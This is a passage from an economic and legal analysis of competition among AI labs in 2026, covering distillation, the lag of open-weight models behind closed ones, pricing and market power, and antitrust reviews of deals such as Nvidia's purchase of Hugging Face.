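A follower that collected 10 million answers of 2,000 tokens each would pay $400,000 for the 20 billion tokens, at Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens. The base model costs far more, so distillation doesn't remove the need for chips. It replaces some of the expensive work that comes afterwards, such as paying experts to write good answers. Labs generally hide much of a model's reasoning, so the follower sees only the finished text, and copying a leader's answers isn't a reliable way to overtake it.

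Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

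### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models make the lag easy to measure because their release dates and scores are public. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a version of the Artificial Analysis index that keeps scores comparable over time. For each open-weight model, he found the first date when a publicly sold proprietary model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

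The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found that it performed like a four-month-old closed model on narrow hacking tasks and like a seven-month-old one on longer simulated attacks. Open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind in the institute's earlier tests.

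| Source | What the tests cover | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |

Timing explains some of the difference. Barry's comparison came out on 16 October, before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The gap also grows by a day every day between releases, so Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later.

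The choice of tests probably matters more. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Public scores may therefore make followers look closer to the leaders than they would be on a customer's unusual problem. Long, specialised tasks such as breaking into a network may also depend on training that is harder to copy than general knowledge. Mantell and Stewart add that some of the cybersecurity scores rest on only a few tests.

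The lag has been about three to seven months, a short time for an ordinary business, but it has not closed in two years. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Imitation keeps the leaders from getting far ahead, but no imitator has clearly overtaken them yet.

### Competition or selling below cost

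We would expect competition to lower prices, but a firm with market power also lowers its price when its costs fall. If the cost of supplying a million tokens drops from $10 to $2 and the seller keeps charging three times its cost, the price drops from $30 to $6. Both fall by 80 per cent. Something similar happens with chips, where a dollar buys more computing power every year while Nvidia's gross margin stays near 75 per cent.

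Prices might also be low because labs are selling at a loss to win a position they can exploit later. Stiglitz thinks courts are wrong to treat this as implausible. The AI industry has much of what his argument requires, including large sunk costs, patient investors and companies that can subsidise their models from other businesses.

To tell whether this is happening, we need to compare the price of each product with the cost of serving one more customer. A lab's total loss doesn't show this because it includes research spending. A lab could charge twice what each answer costs to produce and still lose billions because of its research. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, including research, which left an operating loss of nearly $21 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

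Anthropic's accounts allow a rough version of this test. In the third quarter of 2026, its total cost of compute and infrastructure, including research, was under 60 per cent of revenue. Sacra, a research firm, cautions that this doesn't establish a gross margin, but it does set an upper limit on the computing cost of serving customers. If cloud marketplaces also kept a quarter of the sales they handled, the two costs together would be at most about 70 per cent of revenue. So Anthropic's average price was well above its cost of serving customers.

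Anthropic's prices also nearly covered its research costs. After a profit of $974 million, it made an operating loss in the third quarter, but the loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, according to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026). Without that charge, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

An average can hide a product that loses money. If a subscriber pays $200 a month and runs coding agents that use $1,000 worth of chip time, Anthropic sells that subscription far below cost, even though its business customers pay more than enough to cover the loss. A court would have to examine subscriptions separately.

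OpenAI is harder to judge because it has many more free users. Goldstein and Salib guess that serving customers cost it about $5 billion in 2025, which would put its revenue well above that cost. But its free answers bring in no revenue directly. Giving them away could be ordinary marketing, like a free sample, or a way to gather users before competitors can, and both would look the same in the accounts.

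Open-weight models help test for predatory pricing. Any cloud company can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and charge people to use it. These hosts have no research costs to recover and no hope of a monopoly on a model anyone can run, so their prices should be close to the cost of serving customers. If a lab sold a model of similar size for much less, predation would be more plausible, but labs keep the size of their models secret, which limits the test. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, charges $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.1 Sol and half what Anthropic charges for Opus 5.5, according to Willison. These prices give no sign that the American leaders are undercutting an imitator. Anthropic's higher price suggests instead that a small lead in quality gives a lab some market power.

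Open weights also make it harder for a lab to recoup its losses, which is the other thing a plaintiff must prove. A price war can bankrupt a developer, but the models it has already published remain available. Suppose a lab loses $20 billion driving out its rivals, and customers then consider its model worth 10 per cent more than the best open one. If they use tokens each year that would cost $50 billion from a company hosting the open model, the lab can charge them about $5 billion extra a year. It would need four years to recover its losses, provided that no newcomer appears and no better open model comes out in that time. If developers stop publishing weights, the surviving lab's advantage grows with each new model, and it could recover the money much sooner.

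The labs' own forecasts would be the most direct evidence. OpenAI's plans for research spending make sense only in a much larger market or one with fewer competitors. Forecasts based on higher prices after a rival's exit would support Stiglitz's suspicion, while forecasts based on lower costs and more customers would point to ordinary investment.

### What could end imitation

Followers can copy only what the leading labs let them see, and those labs may start showing less. More than two dozen people familiar with the debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both labs have far more powerful models than those on sale, and that staff are arguing about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann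 hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

Raschka's 93-day gap is between public models, and he notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a lab keeps a model to itself for six months, and a follower matches it three months after its release, the follower is nine months behind. The follower also cannot distil the model until its release. Meanwhile, the lab could sell what the model produces, such as software or scientific results, and enter other industries with a tool that nobody else can buy. The OECD worries about a milder version, in which labs give selected partners early access and so favour firms that are already large.

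But holding models back would be expensive. According to Tully, Anthropic has signed compute contracts worth $630 billion and can't cancel about 70 per cent of them. A lab with those bills could hardly stop selling its best models while rivals kept selling theirs. Both companies told Mills that safety could slow their releases. An Anthropic spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

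A limited release has already failed to stop imitation once. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could build complete cyberattacks by itself. By September Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). Z.ai could not have queried Mythos freely, so it must have learned mostly from its own research or from other models.

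AI that speeds up the leaders' own research is probably a greater threat to followers. Epoch AI found that the average lag of four months in 2026 equaled 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The leaders were therefore gaining about 2 points a month. If their internal models doubled that pace, a follower could stay four months behind while the gap grew to 16 points and its product became much less useful by comparison. Followers can use AI in their research too, but their AI is weaker and they have fewer chips for experiments.

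User feedback may become another advantage that followers can't copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed labs will pull ahead where they can train models directly on users' reactions. A developer that releases its weights sees little of how people use the model on other companies' computers.

Limits on distillation have had less effect so far. After Anthropic strengthened its defences, Chinese developers released only lighter models for about two months, and some observers concluded that these developers had depended on copying. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, treats Kimi K3.1 Pro as proof that they had not. Moonshot attributes the earlier Kimi K3 to its own changes in model design and training method. One model is weak evidence, and Moonshot may have collected data before the defences tightened. Still, a follower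 that loses access to one leader's outputs can turn to another's, so one lab can't stop distillation on its own.

The cost of using models could matter more than the cost of copying them. An AI agent reads files, tries things and corrects itself, so it uses far more tokens than a chatbot. At $10 per million tokens, a 1,000-token answer costs one cent, while an agent that uses 5 million tokens on a task costs $50. The OECD points out that total bills can therefore rise even as the price per token falls. A company that copies a model cheaply still needs the chips to run it for millions of customers.

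Moonshot ran into this problem in July 2026, when it stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. It still planned to publish the weights. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains this as a way to spread the model through other companies' data centres. That solves the chip shortage but sends much of the revenue to the hosts, and Moonshot needs revenue to train its next model.

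### Whether some market power helps innovation

If imitation became instant, nobody could earn back the cost of inventing anything. Goldstein and Salib argue from this that a little market power may be good for AI. They draw on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for a theory of growth built on Schumpeter's idea of temporary monopoly.

A head start over imitators works like a very short patent. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month above the cost of serving customers until competitors match it. The developer then needs a lead of at least two months to recover its investment.

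*Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Aghion, Howitt and colleagues, later showed that the effect of competition on innovation depends on how close the companies are in technology. Suppose two labs have equally good models, and either would earn $10 billion if it pulled ahead. If they compete mildly and earn $4 billion each while level, pulling ahead gains a lab $6 billion. If they compete fiercely and earn only $1 billion each, pulling ahead gains $9 billion, so they have more reason to innovate.

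The opposite is true for a lab that has fallen behind and earns nothing. Catching up is worth $4 billion under mild competition but only $1 billion under fierce competition, so the lab may give up. Aghion and colleagues studied British companies between 1973 and 1994 and found the most innovation, measured by patents, at intermediate levels of competition. But when the economist Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis for American manufacturers, he found that more competition was associated with slightly less innovation across the whole range.

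The leading labs are close together, with October scores of 169, 169 and 166. By this reasoning, they don't need protected profits to keep innovating, because each has a strong incentive to pull ahead of the others. The argument for some market power applies better to followers such as Moonshot, which need to expect a profit from catching up. It doesn't work well as a defense of the leaders, because a merger or an exclusive contract that raised their profits would do little for the companies behind them.

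### Higher prices and lower wages

Market power in AI could also do more harm than market power in most other goods, because AI can replace workers. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, both former chief economists of the Justice Department's antitrust division, model this in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025). Companies in the model can do some work with either employees or AI, which they buy from a supplier with market power. The employees they replace look for other jobs, which pushes down wages in those jobs. Cheaper goods would ordinarily make up for some of that loss, but the supplier's high price keeps much of the saving from reaching customers. People can therefore lose as workers without gaining much as consumers.

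Suppose an insurer pays a clerk $20 to process a claim, and AI could do it with $2 worth of computing. If AI suppliers compete, they charge about $2, and competition between insurers passes the $18 saving on to policyholders. A monopolist can charge $19. The insurer still switches, because it saves $1, so the clerk loses the job either way. But policyholders save $1 instead of $18, and the supplier keeps $17.

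This example makes the monopolist look worse than it usually would be, because the wage cost of real tasks varies. Suppose wage costs are spread evenly from $0 to $20 per task, and an AI supplier must charge the same price for every task. With competition the price is $2, and AI takes over 90 per cent of the tasks. A monopolist earns the most by charging $11, and AI takes over only 45 per cent. Market power halves the number of jobs that AI replaces, which may protect wages for a while. But customers save only a quarter as much in total, so they gain half as much for each job lost.

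At present the supplier in this example would struggle to keep its price at $11. A company a few months behind would offer nearly the same service for $3, and most insurers wouldn't pay almost four times as much for the newest model. The supplier could keep charging $11 if followers fell so far behind that their models couldn't process the claims.

Countries without leading labs would be especially exposed. Some of a US monopolist's profits would go to American shareholders and taxpayers. The OECD expects countries that import AI to capture only a limited share of these profits, while their workers would face the same competition.

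## Antitrust enforcement in AI: partnerships, mergers and court cases

Since 2023, competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union have looked into almost every large deal between a big technology company and an AI start-up, and have blocked none of them. Most of the inquiries ended because the deal fell outside the merger rules or because the start-up was too small to affect competition much, though the record seems to fit Stiglitz's complaint about lax enforcement. The last big deal the authorities stopped was Nvidia's $40 billion bid for Arm, the British company whose processor designs run most of the world's phones. Nvidia gave up in February 2022, two months after the FTC sued to block it.

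### How deals avoid merger review

Companies must notify the American agencies before buying voting shares or assets worth more than about $134 million, and then wait, usually for 30 days, to complete the purchase. The rule doesn't cover non-voting shares, such as those Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic.

Cloud companies often pay for such stakes partly in cloud credit, or require the lab to spend the money on their cloud. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a lab on condition that the lab spends $3 billion of it on the company's cloud services, which cost $1.5 billion to provide. The cloud company pays a net $2.5 billion for a stake that would cost a pension fund $4 billion, so it can outbid ordinary investors. The advantage shrinks when chips are scarce, because the cloud company could have rented the chips to someone else at full price.

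Other deals combine a licence with hiring. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the roughly 70 employees of Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection carried on as a smaller company with a different business. The merger reporting rules don't treat a non-exclusive licence or the hiring of employees as a purchase of assets. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI.

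Nvidia did the same on a much larger scale with the chip start-up Groq, paying $20 billion to license its technology and hire its top executives. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia structured the deal this way to avoid a merger review, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

Section 7 of the Clayton Act applies to acquisitions of any size, so a deal can be illegal even if nobody has to report it. But when no report is required, the agencies don't get a waiting period to review the deal before it closes. Hiring deals are also hard to undo afterward, because a court can't order engineers back to their old employer the way it can order a company to sell a factory.

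Stricter merger enforcement may have encouraged these partnerships. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the big companies came to fear merger review after regulators scrutinized their acquisitions. Microsoft's purchase of the games maker Activision took two years to clear in Europe, and British regulators made Facebook sell the image library Giphy. Partnerships gave these companies much of what they wanted from a start-up without the delay.

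### What the agencies decided

| Deal | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | UK, September 2024 | A merger, but harmless |
| Amazon and Anthropic | UK, September 2024 | Anthropic too small in Britain to qualify |
| Google and Anthropic | UK, November 2024 | Google lacked enough influence |
| Nvidia and Run:ai | European Commission, December 2024 | Approved without conditions |
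| Microsoft and OpenAI | UK, March 2025 | Influence since 2019, but no control |
| Nvidia and Groq | US Justice Department | Inquiry reported in September 2026 |
| Nvidia and Hugging Face | US Justice Department | Inquiry reported in October 2026 |

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) did the most to test whether partnerships count as mergers. British law is well suited to this because gaining material influence over another company's policy can count as a merger, even with a small stake.

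In the Inflection case, the CMA decided that a team and its know-how can amount to a business, so hiring nearly all of the staff was a merger. At least in Britain, companies can therefore in principle no longer avoid merger review by hiring a company's staff instead of buying the company. The CMA still approved the deal because few people used Inflection's chatbot, Pi. Germany's cartel office took a similar view of the hiring but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for the office to act.

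The OpenAI decision is more troubling for anyone worried about partnerships. British law recognises a merger when a company moves up from no influence to material influence, or from there to control. The CMA thought Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019, when OpenAI was a small research lab that few regulators were watching. The CMA normally has four months to act after a deal becomes public. Microsoft invested billions more as OpenAI grew, but the CMA decided it hadn't moved up to control, so there was no new merger to review. A company that invests early can therefore escape review as its partner grows.

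In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships, and a year later its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The staff found that the three partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment. The cloud companies received rights to a share of revenue or profits, to consultation on important decisions and, in some cases, to exclusivity. The labs had to spend a large part of the money on their investor's cloud. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for labs to switch cloud providers, give the cloud companies sensitive information about competitors, and leave less computing power for other developers. The study was not an enforcement action, and the FTC has not sued over any of the partnerships.

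People could reasonably disagree about whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. A former head of litigation in the FTC's competition bureau argues in the Financial Times' *AI poses a new antitrust problem* that the cloud companies hold "controlling stakes", which they use to steer AI towards their own infrastructure. The best test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and told Microsoft only at the last minute, whereas it would have consulted an owner. But Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him, and he was back in charge within five days. Microsoft couldn't stop the decision, but it had enough power to help reverse it.

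Since then the labs have become less dependent on any one investor, because each now rents computing power from several companies. This happened because chips were scarce and the labs' revenue grew, without any agency ordering it. The British decision that Microsoft lacked control looks more justified now than it did at the time. So does the FTC staff's concern about spending commitments, which have grown into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

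### Nvidia and Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, the site where developers share open-weight models, for $12.9 billion. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and hosts over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for USD 12.9 billion*. *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) reports that about $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion to employees who stay. Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

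Nvidia and Hugging Face don't compete much, so the merger would hardly change the HHI of any market. The possible harm is vertical. A developer who downloads a model usually also uses Hugging Face's software to run it, and that software has to work with each kind of chip. Without dropping support for rival chips such as AMD's and Google's, Nvidia could have each new model running perfectly on its own chips on the first day and take a few months to fix the problems on the others.

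Nvidia has far more to gain from selling chips than from running Hugging Face. Hugging Face's annual revenue is only $150 million, so Nvidia is paying about 86 times revenue. If favouring its own chips on the site raised this year's expected sales of up to $428 billion by a tenth of one per cent, Nvidia would earn about $320 million more in gross profit, over twice Hugging Face's annual revenue. Nvidia could lose many of Hugging Face's paying customers and still make more money overall.

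Developers could respond by leaving, since anyone may copy most of the models and host them elsewhere, and a Chinese site, ModelScope, already offers many of the same files. But people who publish models and people who look for them both go where the other group already is. A small bias towards Nvidia's chips probably wouldn't make 18 million users move together, though blocking AMD outright might.

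Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open and to support other companies' chips and clouds. It also presents Hugging Face as an open alternative to closed systems such as OpenAI's, and this argument deserves some weight. Free models increase demand for chips, because everyone who downloads one needs a computer to run it, so Nvidia has a good reason to fund Hugging Face and developers of open models. Stan reports that Nvidia is in talks to buy or invest further in one such developer, Reflection AI. More money for open models would put more pressure on the leading labs.

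The merger could therefore increase competition in AI models while reducing it in chips. Ten civil society groups made this point to the European authorities. Bologa reports that they fear Europe would replace dependence on a few model developers with dependence on a single chip company.

In late October Reuters reported that the Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia's deal with Hugging Face would let it "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", and whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt its rivals. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). By 29 October there had been no public sign of a "second request", the demand for documents that begins an in-depth investigation and stops the companies from closing the deal until they comply.

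The questions are part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. It covers Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai and of SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that officials are also asking whether Nvidia offered bigger allocations of chips to customers who agreed to buy its networking equipment and Groq processors. This could be the most important part of the investigation. In a shortage, customers value extra chips more than a discount, so such an offer could lead them to buy a lot of networking equipment from Nvidia that they would otherwise have bought elsewhere.

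In *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in July that France's competition authority had almost completed its investigation of Nvidia.

### The European turnover problem

The European Commission reviews a merger only if the companies' turnover is large enough. Normally, at least two of them must each have turnover of more than €250 million in the EU. Hugging Face would fall short of that even if all its customers were European. A second test lowers the threshold to €100 million but also requires substantial turnover in at least three member states, which Hugging Face probably doesn't have. Because Hugging Face gives most of its service away, turnover is a poor guide to its importance.

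Member states can refer a smaller deal to the European Commission under Article 22 of the EU's merger regulation. The Commission wanted to use referrals against "killer acquisitions", in which a big company buys a start-up to shut it down. Companies called this overreach. In September 2024, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission can't accept a referral from a country that has no power to review the deal itself.

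That left countries with "call-in" powers, which let an authority demand a review of a deal below its usual thresholds. Italy used its power on Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers get more work out of their AI chips, and then referred the case to the European Commission. The Commission found no competition problem, but Nvidia sued to annul the decision to review the deal. Annulment would make it harder for the Commission to review future deals.

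Nvidia argues that Italy's power is too loosely defined and discretionary to support a referral after the Illumina ruling, and that Italy made its request too late (Official Journal of the European Union, *Nvidia v Commission*, 2025). At a hearing in March, the judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before the Italian courts (Boyce, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*, 2026). The General Court, the EU's second-highest, is due to rule on 16 December 2026.

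If Nvidia wins its first argument, the European Commission will lose its main way to review the Hugging Face deal and most purchases of AI start-ups with low sales. If Nvidia wins only on timing, authorities will have to act faster in future cases. If it loses, a country with call-in powers could refer the Hugging Face deal to the Commission, subject to the same time limits.

There would be other ways to review deals even after a defeat. Germany and Austria can examine those worth more than €400 million and €200 million respectively, if the target does significant business in the country concerned. The $12.9 billion price of Hugging Face is many times either threshold. A price threshold suits AI better than a turnover threshold because buyers pay for what they expect a start-up to become.

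### Google, Meta and Arm

The American government has won one major case that directly affects AI. In August 2024 Judge Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, mainly by paying Apple and others to make it the default. When he decided on remedies in September 2025, he treated AI companies as the most promising challengers to Google. His order lasts six years and contains several things they can use:

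- Google may not sign exclusive contracts for its search engine, its Chrome browser or its Gemini assistant, so a phone maker that installs Gemini is free to install ChatGPT too.
- It must give qualified competitors some of its search index and some records of what users clicked.
- It must sell them search results for a limited period, which helps a chatbot that needs current information but has no search engine.

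Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome or stop paying for default placement, but he barred exclusive deals and later limited default deals to one year. Letting the payments continue matters because the experiment that paid Google users to try Bing suggests that defaults had protected Google more than data did. An AI start-up that wants to be the default on a phone still has to outbid Google. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to postpone the data sharing. The government filed its own appeal in February.

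Wheeler and Baer (2025), in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era*, conclude that antitrust law made for slow-moving industries can't deal with AI, and ask Congress to write new rules. Baer used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, so he isn't hostile to lawsuits. The slow pace of the Google case supports their conclusion. The government sued in October 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and the remedy came almost five years after the suit.

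The FTC's case against Meta took longer and failed. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and the FTC let both deals through. In 2020 it sued to undo them. On 18 November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC hadn't proved that Meta has a monopoly now, whether or not it had one in the past. The FTC had defined a market for sharing with friends and family, in which Meta's main competitor was Snapchat. Boasberg found that people also use TikTok and YouTube as substitutes. When TikTok briefly shut down in the United States, many of its users spent more time on Instagram and Facebook. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

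The ruling would make it hard to sue a leading AI lab. Suppose the FTC sued a lab with 70 per cent of the market for coding models in 2027 and the case took five years. The FTC would have to show that the lab still had monopoly power in 2032, in a market that other kinds of AI agents might have entered by then. A lab that lost its lead in the meantime would win the case. This is sensible if the lab lost its lead to better products, since there would be nothing left to fix. But a lab could also use several years of market power to establish itself in another business before the court ruled.

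Blocking a merger in advance is quicker, as the Arm case shows. The FTC worried that Nvidia would use Arm's designs to weaken competitors who depended on them. Arm stayed independent and has started competing with its own customers in data-centre chips. According to Bologa, Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that the FTC was investigating whether Arm was using its control of those designs against those customers. Preventing a merger doesn't remove the market power of the company being bought, and Arm now has a similar incentive to use that power against competitors.

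### Who enforces the law now

The Justice Department's investigations have continued without Gail Slater, who was supposed to lead them. The Senate confirmed her as head of the antitrust division in March 2025, and she favoured tough enforcement against big technology companies, but she left in February 2026. Two of her deputies had been dismissed the previous summer in a dispute over a settlement that let Hewlett Packard Enterprise buy its competitor Juniper Networks. The questions about Hugging Face came eight months after she left, which suggests that career staff can keep an investigation going, although officials appointed by the president still decide whether to sue.

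The Economist's *AI boom and MAGA politics fuel trillion-dollar deal frenzy* describes President Trump as combining a light touch on antitrust with the use of deals to coerce companies. Asked about a merger involving Hugging Face, the Justice Department declined to comment but, unusually for an antitrust authority, expressed support for the industry, saying it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence".

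The written rules have changed less than the officials who enforce them. The 2023 merger guidelines, which the FTC chairman kept in force, cover almost everything that worries critics of the AI deals, including minority stakes, mergers that let a company restrict what its rivals need, and purchases that extend a dominant position into another market. Sharma, an economist who runs the advocacy group NextGen Competition, wants the agencies to use the guidelines to unwind the technology companies' stakes in AI labs. But the guidelines only describe what the agencies might challenge, and a judge decides whether a challenge succeeds.

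American antitrust officials have opened many investigations in AI, but enforcement is weak in that they have not brought a case against a frontier lab or the partnerships that support the labs. Several of the obstacles come from the law, such as *Trinko* and the requirement to prove a current monopoly, so a more aggressive administration would have faced them too.

### If the merger rules of the 1960s had applied since 2014

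The stricter antitrust law of the 1960s would have barred fewer AI deals than one might expect, although Stiglitz's argument implies that it would have left AI less concentrated.

Google paid a reported £400 million for DeepMind in 2014. The 1968 merger guidelines relied mostly on market shares, so the purchase of a company with almost no sales would have passed under them too. The government could also object when a dominant company bought a likely entrant to its own market, but in 2014 nobody could have proved that a lab training software to play Atari games was about to enter the search market. Only a total ban on acquisitions by dominant companies would have stopped the deal, and no such ban existed even in the 1960s.

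The cloud companies' stakes in AI labs would have been more open to legal challenge. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over a 23 per cent stake in General Motors that it had bought some forty years earlier. Du Pont sold General Motors about two-thirds of its paint, and the Court thought the stake had helped it win the business. A cloud company that owns part of a lab and sells it computing power is in a very similar position. The Court also held that the government may sue whenever a stake begins to threaten competition, so an investment that was harmless at first can become illegal later.

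Under the 1968 merger guidelines, the government would ordinarily challenge a merger between a supplier with at least 10 per cent of its market and a customer that made at least 6 per cent of the purchases. Microsoft had well over 10 per cent of the cloud computing market when it invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, but OpenAI bought a trivial share of the world's cloud services. By 2023, when Microsoft reportedly invested another $10 billion, the government could have argued that the relevant market was computing power for AI, in which OpenAI was one of the largest buyers. Amazon's investments in Anthropic would have been open to the same challenge by about 2024. Google's investments in Anthropic could also have been challenged as a deal between competitors.

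These rules would have come into force just as the labs most needed money. OpenAI had collected only about $130 million in donations when Microsoft first invested, and as a charity it had failed to raise the billions it thought it needed. Amazon had promised Anthropic $8 billion by the end of 2024, roughly eighteen times what Anthropic spent on compute in 2023. Venture capital and sovereign funds might have replaced some of the money. They have since invested on that scale, but in 2019 and 2023 they had much less reason to expect a profit.

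An independent DeepMind would have faced the same problem sooner. It lost about £470 million in 2018, and Google later wrote off £1.1 billion in loans to the company. Without Google, DeepMind might have grown into another OpenAI, shrunk into a small research group, or sold itself to Facebook, which had also wanted to buy it. The sale to Google also gave others a reason to start competing labs. In 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that year, and seven people who left OpenAI later founded Anthropic. If a regulator had stopped Google from buying DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic might never have been founded.

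Suppose strict merger rules had given DeepMind a 30 per cent chance of surviving as an extra frontier lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic each a 25 per cent chance of failing for lack of money. The expected number of labs would have fallen by 0.2. With a 10 per cent chance of failure each, it would have risen by 0.1. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but any plausible values give a small rise or fall, so stricter merger rules would not clearly have produced more frontier labs.

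In November 2024 the Justice Department asked Mehta, the judge in the Google case, to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt its ability to raise money and compete. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, saying it might have unintended consequences for AI, and asked only for advance notice of new investments. Anthropic's revenue has since passed OpenAI's, which makes the department's caution look wise. However, Anthropic had an interest in keeping a rich shareholder, so its objection was not neutral evidence.

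The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, goes further and argues that judging an industry by its number of firms gets the causes backwards, because innovation creates market structure. This explains OpenAI's rise better than it explains the terms of the partnerships. A rule that let cloud companies invest but barred exclusivity and long spending commitments would have given the labs more freedom to choose their suppliers. The labs would still have received most of the money, though probably not all of it, since investors were paying partly for those terms. The number of labs might have been the same, with the cloud companies keeping less of the profit.

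### If AI investment collapses

Merger rules would most affect the number of labs if investors stopped funding their losses. Wheeler warns that such a bust, like the railroads', could let the strongest labs buy the rest.

Railroad construction in the United States went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. At its peak in the early 1870s, it cost $400 million a year, nearly 5 per cent of GDP, according to Fortune (2026). A few financiers then combined bankrupt lines. By the early 1900s seven groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. The Sherman Act of 1890 was already law during much of that consolidation but did not prevent it. In 1904 the Supreme Court broke up one of the largest combinations, which had joined the competing north-western lines of James J. Hill and J.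 P. Morgan, but most of the mergers had already happened.

The AI industry is similarly divided between strong and weak companies. The technology giants can pay for AI out of their other profits, while OpenAI and nearly every smaller lab depend on investors. The giants would lose a lot of money in a crash, but they would survive and could buy what remained of the weaker companies.

Leading competitors would also be willing to pay the most for a failing lab. Suppose the lab's business would earn any owner $5 billion a year, and a leading competitor would earn another $3 billion a year from its existing models because it had one fewer rival. The lab would be worth $5 billion a year to an outsider and $8 billion to the competitor, so the competitor would win the auction. Customers would pay the extra $3 billion a year through higher prices. Dasgupta and Stiglitz used the same logic in 1980 to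 explain why a monopolist outspends a newcomer.

Merger law determines whether a competitor may buy a failing lab. Suppose five labs have equal shares, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of 2,000. If one of the other four buys the failing lab, the HHI rises to 2,800, and the agencies will presume that the merger is illegal. If the failing lab closes instead and the four survivors divide its customers equally, the HHI rises to 2,500. If an outsider buys it, the HHI stays at 2,000.

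A competitor can still win approval with the failing-firm defence if it shows that the target would probably go out of business, couldn't recover by reorganising in bankruptcy, and has no less harmful buyer. The defence normally fails if an outsider offers more than the assets' liquidation value, even if that offer is lower than the competitor's.

A lab in financial trouble would often fail the second condition because it could reorganise and keep competing. Anthropic's customers, for example, pay well above the cost of serving them. If a lab like that ran out of money, the likely cause would be its commitments to buy computing power, and an American bankruptcy court can release a company from contracts it can't afford. The lab could keep its models, staff and customers and continue with lower costs. But its largest creditors might be the cloud companies to which it owed that money, and creditors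 often end up as owners. Morgan gained control of many railroads by reorganising bankrupt ones.

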